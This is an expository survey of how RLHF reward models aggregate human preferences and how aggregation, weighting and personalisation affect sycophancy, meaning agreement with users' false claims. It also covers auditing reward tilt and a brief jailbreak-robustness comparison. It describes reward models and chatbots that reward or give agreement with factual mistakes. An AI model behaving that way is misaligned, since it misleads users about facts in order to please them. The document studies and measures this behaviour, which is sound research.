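Here ℓᵢ is the training loss on that comparison, and ∇ℓᵢ is the direction of parameter change that would increase that loss fastest. H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model, and ∇f describes how the property f changes with the parameters. A positive result means that giving the comparison more weight would increase f.

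In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions could find sycophantic labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and switched the winner in 4.17% of them to favour the more sycophantic answer. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and calculated how much each label worsened the model's performance on 171 trusted comparisons, in which the winning answer was helpful and objective.

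The method gave a switched label a worse score than an ordinary one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time. The method is useful for choosing which labels to inspect, but too inaccurate for deleting labels automatically. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary labels would catch about 20% of the switched ones, and only about one in seven flagged labels would be switched.

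The researchers also looked for real mistakes in the original dataset, using trusted comparisons chosen to expose a bias towards long answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This shows that the method can find errors, though these results concern length.

As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough for good results, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the method gave a switched label the worse score only 62% of the time. The computing time was manageable. For 100,000 comparisons, the preparation took about 11 hours and the influence calculation about 90 seconds.

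Min and colleagues did not compare kinds of user, but a developer could use the formula to do so. The developer could set f to the difference in reward tilt between two user cues, measured on matched prompts, and calculate each label's influence on that difference. Adding up these scores by rater group would show whether one group's labels account for most of the difference. The formula approximates the effect of small changes, and removing a whole group's labels is a large one, so the developer should confirm the result by training a second reward model without those labels.

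## How votes are combined into one reward

After checking the raters' choices, a developer has to combine them into one reward. When several people judge the same pair of answers, the developer might keep every vote or record only the majority's choice. Votes are combined even when only one person judges each pair, as in most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT, because a reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. Every pipeline therefore has an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. If 100 users each claim that antibiotics cure flu, and a different rater judges the answers for each user, the reward model can't keep a separate score for each rater. It learns roughly one difference in score between agreeing and correcting answers, in favor of whichever kind best fits all 100 choices.

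### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule Bradley-Terry training follows. They use "hidden context" for any information that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model, such as who the rater was or how the rater understood the instructions. They prove that when this information is missing, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule much older than machine learning. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the answers to the same prompt, when a random member of the pool judges each comparison. With m answers:

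Borda(a) = (1/m) Σ_b P(a beats b)

The sum includes a itself, which counts as half a win.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. Training adjusts each score until no small change would make the raters' choices more probable. At that point, for every answer a:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

Here σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a lead in score into a chance of winning. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number that raters give it. Every answer is compared with the same opponents, so one answer has more predicted wins than another only if its score is higher. The answer with more actual wins must therefore have the higher score.

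The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. It determines the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

With only two answers, the Borda count favours the one that more raters chose. With three or more, it can favour an answer even though most raters prefer another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the three options could be an agreeing answer, a correction and an evasive answer. The agreeing answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the correction beats the evasive answer 90% of the time. The Borda counts are 0.57 for agreement, 0.60 for correction and 0.33 for evasion, so the reward model ranks the correction first. Its fitted scores predict that agreement would beat the correction in about 46% of comparisons, instead of the actual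 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Borda count to favour consensus options over divisive ones. An analyst who looks only at mixed pairs could therefore predict the wrong reward tilt if the training data also contain other kinds of answer.

### The Pell Grant example

The Borda count also doesn't reflect how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and two possible answers have the following invented benefits.

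| Customers | Share | Answer that explains the grant | Answer with other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Low income | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Average benefit | | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Explaining the grant does more good on average, but it wins only 20% of comparisons if each customer picks the answer that helps them more. Its Borda count is then 0.35, against 0.65 for the other answer, and its score is 1.39 points lower. If the starting policy explained the grant half the time, training with β = 2 would cut that to 6%. Raising the benefit to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 would change nothing, because each student would still cast one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, which doesn't measure how far ahead the top answer is.

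Votes record which answer each rater prefers but not by how much, so no method of counting them can always identify the answer that is better on average. Suppose that in one population, half the raters gain 3 points from answer B compared with answer A, and the other half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 point and half lose 3. Both populations split their votes evenly, yet B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. To learn how much an answer matters to people, a developer has to ask them directly.

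Context may also be less hidden than the theorem assumes. HH-RLHF combines judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues found that reward models could predict from the prompt which standard applied. To hide the standard, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. A reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help, compared with 52% for a model trained on helpfulness labels alone and 4% for one trained on harmlessness labels alone.

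Under author-coupled labelling, a cue about the user is also a cue about the rater, so the reward model combines votes separately within each kind of user it can recognise. When the developer assigns raters at random, the cue gives no information about the rater, and the whole pool of raters decides how the model should treat every user.

### The incentive to misreport

Raters can sometimes get a better result under the Borda count by lying. Suppose 100 raters compare an agreeing answer, a correction and a nonsensical answer, and each rater judges all three pairs. Fifty-five prefer the correction to the agreeing answer, 45 prefer the agreeing answer, and everyone puts the nonsensical answer last. The correction gets 55 + 100 = 155 votes and the agreeing answer gets 45 + 100 = 145. If 11 of the 45 pretend to prefer the nonsensical answer to the correction, the correction drops to 144 votes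 and the agreeing answer comes first.

This works only when the data contain a third answer and the liars have some idea of how others will vote. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time has little reason or opportunity to lie this way. An organised group of users voting on answers about a cause they care about might have both. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a recent defence, the Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters can gain little by misreporting.

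### Choosing a rule explicitly

When several people judge each item, the developer can choose how to turn their judgments into training data for the reward model. Ali and colleagues compared five rules for doing this, using the toxicity ratings from their survey. They used DPO to train seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each version of the data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in that score from before DPO.

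| Rule | What goes into training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | Each person's rating, as a separate example | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One random rater | One person's rating for each item | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

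Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting discards it. Their results only partly support this, because the rules for combining votes also left different amounts of training data. With about three raters per item, keeping every vote gave roughly three times as many examples as choosing one rater at random. Both rules preserve the same mix of opinions on average, so the difference between −0.242 and −0.146 probably comes mostly from the extra data. Requiring full consensus gave the worst result, but raters disagreed on about 85% of items, so this rule left little training data.

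Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since both give one rating per item, and averaging did clearly better. But three people using a five-point scale will often give three different ratings. The majority rule then picks one at random, which may be why it did barely better than the random rater. The experiment also measured toxicity, not agreement with users, so it can't show which rule gives the smallest accommodation gap.

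### Majority voting in the toy model

The earlier toy model shows how the rule for combining votes might affect the gap. In that model, 80% of the raters are M raters. Agreeing answers win 64% of mixed pairs for M users and 46% for N users, and training on single votes produces a gap of 34 points.

Now suppose the developer has three independent raters from the same pool judge each pair, and records only the majority's choice. If each rater picks the agreeing answer with probability p, the majority picks it with probability:

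p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For M users this is 0.262 + 0.442 = 70.5%, and for N users it is 0.097 + 0.343 = 44.0%. The corresponding odds are 2.38 and 0.786. With β = 2, training multiplies the starting odds of 30 to 70 by the squares of these odds, which are 5.68 for M users and 0.618 for N users. Agreement rises to 70.9% for M users and falls to 20.9% for N users, so the gap grows from 34 points to 50.

| Rule | Agreeing answer wins (M, N) | Agreement after training (M, N) | Gap |
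|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote, or one random rater | 64%, 46% | 57.5%, 23.7% | 34 points |
| Majority of three | 70.5%, 44.0% | 70.9%, 20.9% | 50 points |
| Full consensus of three | 84.9%, 38.2% | 93.1%, 14.1% | 79 points |
| Every vote, with equal weight for M and N raters | 55%, 55% | 39%, 39% | 0 |

Averaging gives the same result as keeping every vote if the developer trains on the exact share of raters who chose each answer. Full consensus produces the largest gap because it keeps only pairs on which raters were unanimous, and raters unanimously choose the side with more support much more often. The gap here arises with unlimited data, whereas Ali and colleagues' version of full consensus ran short of examples.

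Majority voting has much the same effect as extra optimisation pressure. It multiplies both reward tilts by about 1.5, so single votes with β = 3 would give almost the same rates. Consensus among three raters multiplies the tilts by exactly three. A developer who switches to majority voting could undo most of the change by lowering β, and anyone comparing aggregation rules should check whether the difference remains after adjusting β.

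Coyne traces a sound argument for majority voting on questions of fact to Condorcet, an 18th-century theorist of voting. If each rater is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than one rater. In the toy model, raters are right more often than wrong about N users' claims but not about M users' claims, so majority voting makes the training labels more accurate for N users and less accurate for M users. Raters choose the correction 54% of the time on N users' claims, and a majority of three does so 56% of the time. On M users' claims, the figures are 36% and 29.5%.

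For community standards, Coyne recommends passing on the share of votes instead, because the developer wants to estimate the spread of opinion. When raters act as representatives of the public, Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point but says fairness between groups may require weighting.

### Weighting groups

To weight groups, a developer multiplies each vote by the group's target share divided by its share of the pool. Giving M and N raters equal influence in the toy model means counting each M vote as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each N vote as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The gap disappears, but the estimates become noisier because they depend heavily on a few people. 10,000 votes weighted this way carry about as much information as 6,400 unweighted ones.

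The target need not be equal shares. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the views of a population as a weighted average of its groups' views:

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P(y | x, g)

Here y is an answer to question x, and w_g is group g's share of the population. Each person must belong to exactly one group. If the public is 80% M, these weights leave the original pool unchanged, and the gap stays at 34 points. So a representative pool can still produce unequal agreement. Weighting the two groups equally would give each N rater four times the influence of an M rater, which a developer would need to justify.

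Matching the population's overall percentage is also a poor check on whether weighting worked. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is badly wrong about both, but still matches the overall figure of 50%.

### Which standards a rule should meet

Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, judges voting rules by axioms: conditions that a reasonable rule should satisfy. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

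- **Pareto optimality.** If every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If one ranking matches the majority's choice on every pair, and the reward model is able to express that ranking, it must produce it.

When the reward model can give any score to any answer, Bradley-Terry training satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because it ranks answers as the Borda count does. Ge and colleagues then limit the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, which they consider closer to practice. They prove that training with Bradley-Terry or any of a broad class of similar loss functions can then break both axioms. This reward model can't raise one answer's score without also raising the scores of answers with similar features, so votes on other pairs can override a unanimous preference.

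Recording only the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that, under the same limit, every rule that uses only majority choices fails Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats a unanimous vote the same as a 51% one. They designed another rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, that satisfies both axioms. It builds on Copeland's method, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

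These proofs show that failures can happen, but not how often. Researchers have since tried to reduce them in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than Bradley-Terry training, on both synthetic and real preferences. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately. They found a trade-off between a rule's guarantees and how stably the model trains.

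*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking can follow the majority on every pair. These two axioms also don't require equal treatment of users. In the toy model, most raters prefer agreement with M users and correction of N users, so a rule that follows the majority will produce a gap.

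### Is simple pooling good enough?

A rule can also be judged by the average benefit it delivers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible. They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, based on that person's own benefits on a scale from 0 to 1. A number s, which they call β, measures how sharply choices respond to those benefits and is unrelated to optimisation pressure.

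With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

The Borda count's distortion is at most D² if training places no limit on how far the policy can move. At s = 1, people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time. D is then 1.08, and the Borda count guarantees at least 85% of the best possible average. At s = 5, they pick the better answer 99% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 16%, compared with 39% for the best possible method. Noisier choices improve the guarantee because people who care more are then more likely to vote for what they want, so the vote shares partly reflect how strongly people feel. The vote shares in the Pell Grant example didn't reflect this at all, because everyone always voted for the answer they preferred.

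The guarantee can get much worse when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, as in most real training. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a popular third answer, C, and rarely with each other. The scores of A and B then depend on how often each beats C. If the starting policy almost never produces C, training mainly affects the choice between A and B, but the scores are a poor guide to which of those two raters prefer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with s. Their proof assumes that the compared answers differ greatly from what the policy usually writes, and they leave open what happens when the two match. Their result is a good reason to collect comparisons between answers from the policy itself.

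They recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It looks for a policy whose answers would win, on average, at least half of comparisons against those of any other policy the penalty allows. Its distortion never exceeds D, but it wouldn't remove the gap in the toy model either, because it still follows what most raters prefer.

The case for simple pooling is stronger than these worst-case results suggest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. It also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can protect a model from a small group with dangerous preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that preference training follows the majority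 when a single person judges each comparison. However, the "majority" for each pair is then just one person's vote, which may not match what most people would have chosen. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Oko, Haghtalab (who also worked on the original distortion results) and others, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

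Pooling works well when raters' departures from the average are independent noise. Self-agreement breaks this condition, because a rater who shares the user's false belief tends to overvalue every answer that endorses it. A good average can also hide who loses, which is why *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* traces the losses from pooling between individual participants and between groups.

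Even a method with no distortion could make a model more sycophantic. In these welfare results, anything raters value counts as a benefit, including the pleasure of being told they are right. If M raters enjoyed agreement far more than N raters disliked it, the policy with the highest average benefit would agree with M users' false claims more often.

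## Training that keeps disagreement or adapts to groups and individuals

A reward model that gives each answer one score can't distinguish an answer that every rater finds mediocre from one that half of them love and half hate. Some training methods keep part of that disagreement, and others teach the language model to answer different people differently. No known study has measured the accommodation gap under any of these methods, so the claims below about the gap are inferences, mostly from the toy model. In that model's original pool, 80% of raters are M raters, and ordinary training with β = 2 brings agreement to 57.5% for M users and 23.7% for N users.

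### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary training follows the Borda count, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, to cover the scores that different raters would give. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and treats the scores as a bell curve. When a rater prefers answer a to answer b, the training loss is:

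−log Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expression after the minus sign is the log of the probability that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b. If a's mean is one point higher, a should win 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent a pool of raters split into two camps.

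The predicted spread gives a measure of hidden context, called explained variance:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer)

An r² of 1 means that the prompt and answer fully determine the score. A lower value means that the score also depends on something missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured r² on HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. With the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which. The other version showed the same pattern, with 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

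They then penalised answers with uncertain scores by ranking each answer on the 1st percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, with one safe and one harmful answer in each pair.

| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
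| Bell curve, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores helped only when the researchers used it to penalise disputed answers. They compared scores on existing answers and did not train a policy. The hidden context was the instruction given to raters, not the raters' identities. A low r² doesn't show that groups disagree, because careless rating also lowers it. To test for group disagreement, a developer could train the reward model with and without the rater's group as an input and see whether including it raises r².

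The effect on the accommodation gap would depend on which answers divide the raters. Suppose the reward model recovers the score that each group of raters gives. If both groups value corrections equally but score agreeing answers differently, the 1st percentile of an agreeing answer is the score from raters who reject the claim. The pool contains such raters for both M and N users' claims, so agreement would fall to 16% for both. If the groups instead disagree about corrections, because people who hold the belief find them wrong or insulting, the same penalty would apply to corrections, and agreement would rise to 70% for both. A developer can't tell which case applies from mixed pairs alone, because they show only the difference between two scores. Comparisons with a third kind of answer, such as an admission of uncertainty, could help.

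The bell-curve version would not close the gap in either case. An 80-20 split has the same variance as a 20-80 split, so the variance penalty would shift the log-odds of agreement equally for both kinds of user.

### Modelling each rater

An older method keeps more of the disagreement by modelling every rater separately. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new example. The developer decides how many jury seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors from the dataset to fill those seats and predicts each juror's decision. It then averages the decisions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

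Gordon and colleagues designed the method for classification, but it could also produce a reward if the system predicted which of two answers each juror would choose. In the toy model, a jury of six M raters and six N raters would choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time for both kinds of user. Training on those choices would bring agreement to 39% for both, the same result as giving the two groups' votes equal weight. The practical advantage is that a developer can change the jury without collecting new ratings, and has to state who sits on it. But a jury with the pool's 80-20 split would reproduce the original gap. If the pool has few N raters, the same few people would repeatedly fill the N seats.

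The method works only if individual raters have stable habits that a model can learn. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, looked for such habits in two datasets in which four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained their decisions. In one dataset, after the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences, a classifier identified the annotator from a single judgment 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Averaging 50 judgments by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%. The classifier identified people partly by their writing, such as the length of their explanations, so the result is weaker evidence about preferences between chatbot answers. It still suggests that a developer needs dozens of judgments per person.

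### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model for each group of raters and train one policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. With u standing for a group and r_u for its reward model, the objective is:

max over π of { min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀) }

At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Developers don't need demographic labels, because the method infers the groups from the ratings. It assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's choices most probable, refits each reward model to its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Developers need a record of which rater made each choice, and they must choose the number of groups.

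The main experiments used GPT-4 to simulate raters with two contrasting sets of preferences. With 60 simulated raters split evenly between the groups, the method assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds. To show the limits of a single reward model, the researchers varied the sizes of the two groups. With equal groups, the reward model predicted one group's choices 66.8% of the time and the other's 70.4%. With ten majority raters for every minority rater, it predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42%, which is worse than guessing.

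The policies showed a similar pattern. After training on a single reward from the ten-to-one data, a 7-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With the max-min objective, the figures were 57.5% and 60%. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about seven percentage points. The simulated raters followed explicit instructions, which makes them much easier to sort into groups than real people.

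In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. Compromise is harder when users want agreement with a false claim, because an answer can't both endorse the claim and correct it. Any compromise has to be about how often the model does each.

In the toy model, the compromise is 40% agreement for both kinds of user, assuming they send equal numbers of prompts and success with each group is measured as the policy's gain over the starting policy. This closes the gap, but agreement with N users' false claims rises from 24% to 40%. The objective protects groups of raters from being ignored, but it also treats correcting a group that dislikes being corrected as serving that group badly.

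The outcome depends heavily on how the developer measures success. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, someone could add five points to every score from the M raters' reward model without changing its predictions. N raters would then appear worst off at every step, and training would maximize only their scores. The policy would agree with 16% of M users' false claims and 70% of N users', reversing the gap and making it larger. The inferred groups may also be unrelated to users' beliefs. If the algorithm separates people who like short answers from people who like long ones, serving both groups well need not change the accommodation gap.

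*MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less computation, describes max-min training as unstable and computationally demanding because it requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids separate reward models by applying the worst-group idea to DPO and a related method. It minimises the largest group loss, where a group's loss measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. During training, groups with higher losses gain weight. If two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.5 and 0.7, one update with a step size of 1 gives the second group 55% of the weight. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the missing zero doesn't matter. However, a group whose members choose inconsistently will always have a high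 loss, and may gain weight for that reason alone.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma 2B. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. In the training data, each country's most popular answer was the winner and a random alternative was the loser, so a narrow lead looked the same as unanimity. The method therefore kept disagreement between countries but discarded disagreement within them. The researchers acknowledge that it offers little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst-off group can lower average performance.

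### Rewards conditioned on a group or a person

Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to the prompt, so their method shows how a reward can depend on the group. With DPO, one comparison goes through these steps:

1. **Input.** The prompt x contains a user's claim that antibiotics cure flu. The developer adds a label g for the rater's group and records which answer the rater chose, y₁, and which the rater rejected, y₂.
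2. **Scores.** The implied score of each answer is (1/β) log[π(y | x, g) / π₀(y | x, g)].
3. **Loss.** The loss is −log σ(score of y₁ − score of y₂), where σ is the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. **Update.** Training changes the policy to reduce the loss, multiplied by the group's current weight.

Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen answer 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected answer 0.75 times as likely. With β = 2, the chosen answer's score is then 0.35 higher than the rejected answer's, and the loss falls to 0.53. Because the label is part of the input, the policy can learn to agree with a claim under one label and correct it under another.

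The label describes the rater during training and the user once the model is in use. In the toy model, each user therefore gets answers shaped by raters who share that user's false beliefs. As under author-coupled labelling, the accommodation gap closes but agreement with false claims rises to 70% for both groups. A developer who tracked only the gap would miss this increase.

The gap could also return if the system guesses users' groups wrongly. If it mistook an M user for an N user, it would agree with only 16% of that user's false claims.

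Conditioning the reward on the individual could be worse than conditioning it on the group. In the variation of the toy model where only 60% of each rater group shares the beliefs of the corresponding users, a reward conditioned on the group would bring agreement to 45% for both kinds of user, because the raters who reject the belief still have some influence. A reward learned from each user's own choices would bring it to 70%, because nobody else's judgment would offset the user's preference for being told they are right. A reward model that predicts more accurately what a person likes to hear can reward agreement with that person's mistakes more strongly.

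Individual data probably predicts preferences better than group labels do, as earlier studies cited by Occhipinti and colleagues suggest. Those studies don't show whether a label adds anything once a model has the person's history. A label may still help when a user has no history, though Wu and Bodhwani warn that people within a group can differ substantially and that a label doesn't explain why someone holds a belief. They consider group labels more suitable for defining and auditing a population than for assuming what its members think.

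Telling a model to judge as a member of a group can make it exaggerate how that group differs from others, as an example from Occhipinti and colleagues' dataset shows. Four men and four women rated how offensive an online comment was, and the two groups had the same average. Llama 3.1 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" when told to judge as a woman, and 12% when told to judge as a man. Two of the four women had chosen that rating. The example involves only eight raters and a prompted judge, not a reward model trained on group data. But a conditioned reward model with few ratings from a group might also have to rely on stereotypes from pretraining.

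No known study has measured sycophancy in a personalised reward model. Jain and colleagues write that researchers have a limited understanding of how each approach to personalisation contributes to sycophancy. A direct test would be to train a shared reward model and a personalised one on the same comparisons, then compare how strongly each rewards agreement with false claims.

### Where adapting is right

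Whether a model should adapt to the user depends on the question. Users know best whether they prefer short answers or want a holiday plan without museums, so raters who share their taste are a better guide than the average rater. But whether antibiotics cure flu doesn't depend on who is asking, so a reward that ranks answers to that question differently for different users is wrong for some of them.

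Value questions fall in between. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. A model could prioritize access for people with limited mobility if the user asks, or it could describe the main positions. Either may be reasonable, but the user's priorities shouldn't change what the model says about traffic or accident figures. A model can also agree too much when no fact is at stake, for instance by taking the user's side in every quarrel.

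Existing systems do not keep adaptation within these limits. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with and without access to memories of a user. They scored resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, separately for factual errors and for moral or social dilemmas. Averaged over four memory systems, memory lowered the four models' factual scores by 28 to 44 points and their dilemma scores by 26 to 38. The questions were written to invite agreement and some models were older, such as GPT-4o mini, so the drops may be smaller in everyday use. The memories were supplied when the models answered and were not used to train their reward, but the models gave way on facts at least about as much as on values.

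A developer can state the rule for factual questions precisely. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines two conditions for a model that answers a question Q given evidence C:

- **Pressure independence.** Adding an assertion of authority P must not change the distribution of answers: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | C, Q).
- **Evidence responsiveness.** Replacing C with evidence C′ for the opposite position must change it: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q).

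A personalised reward meets the equivalent of pressure independence if its reward tilt on a factual claim stays the same whatever the group label or personal history. Tone and length can still vary. Evidence responsiveness also matters, because a model that gave everyone the same answer regardless of the evidence would pass the independence test.

To enforce the rule, a developer could use a shared reward for factual correctness and a personalised one for taste, and train a classifier to select between them. The validity labels from Bhattacharjee and colleagues are a starting point because they separate invalid and unsupported claims from value-based and unverifiable ones. The classifier should label each claim rather than each message, because one message can contain both a preference and a factual error.

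The classifier's mistakes could create a new accommodation gap. Suppose the model agrees with 16% of false claims under the shared reward and 70% under the personalised reward. If the classifier mistakes 5% of M users' false claims for matters of taste, but 15% of N users' because it handles their dialect badly, the model would agree with 18.7% of M users' false claims and 24.1% of N users'. Developers should therefore compare the classifier's error rates across user cues, using the same claims for each.

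## How to audit a reward model with matched user descriptions

A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot because it scores answers instead of writing them. When a chatbot gives two users different answers, the difference may be due to chance. With a reward model, an auditor can submit the same answers twice, change only the description of the user, and attribute any change in the scores to that description. Scoring also takes little compute, so an audit can cover thousands of answers. No known study has used this method to test whether the reward tilt depends on who the user is, but several have carried out parts of the test.

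### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt without varying who the user was. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to support the user's stance in 64 of them and to put accuracy first in the other 64. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

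Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The scores favoured correction on most prompts, so a developer who looked only at the overall average could miss the ones where they favoured agreement.

The tilt also predicted whether selecting high-scoring answers would raise or lower agreement with the user. The researchers divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, drew N answers to each from a language model, and kept the answer with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement and fell on the others. The selected answers came from a different model than the answers used to measure the tilt, so the prediction did not depend on one model's way of writing.

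The measurement has two weaknesses. First, the instruction for agreeing answers told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, so those answers may sound more confident and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and they warn that part of the tilt may reflect style. This problem is less serious when comparing users, because a bonus for encouraging answers that is the same for everyone cancels out when the auditor subtracts one user's tilt from another's. Second, some prompts contained no false claim, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

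The three reward models are also fairly old. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes newer ones and reports how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched once the user suggested a wrong one. On MMLU's exam questions, an older DeBERTa model switched 55% of the time and Skywork-Qwen-8B did so 22% of the time. Across four sets of questions, the Skywork model's rate ranged from 20% to 37%. Newer reward models can switch much less often, but they still sometimes reward agreement with a mistake.

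### Why favouring a group's opinions is different

Elle tested which groups' opinions reward models favour, using 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The reward model scored each answer option c to a question q, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities:

P(c | q) = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, c′))

The sum covers all the options. Elle then compared these probabilities with the share of a group that chose each option:

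alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / largest possible distance]

For ordered options, such as "a lot", "some" and "not at all", the distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 means the distributions match exactly.

The seven open reward models differed widely in their alignment with respondents as a whole, which ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a second dataset, PRISM. But they ranked groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the opinion surveys. Agreement between models was strongest for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and weak for ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). The models aligned best with people from the American South with less formal education.

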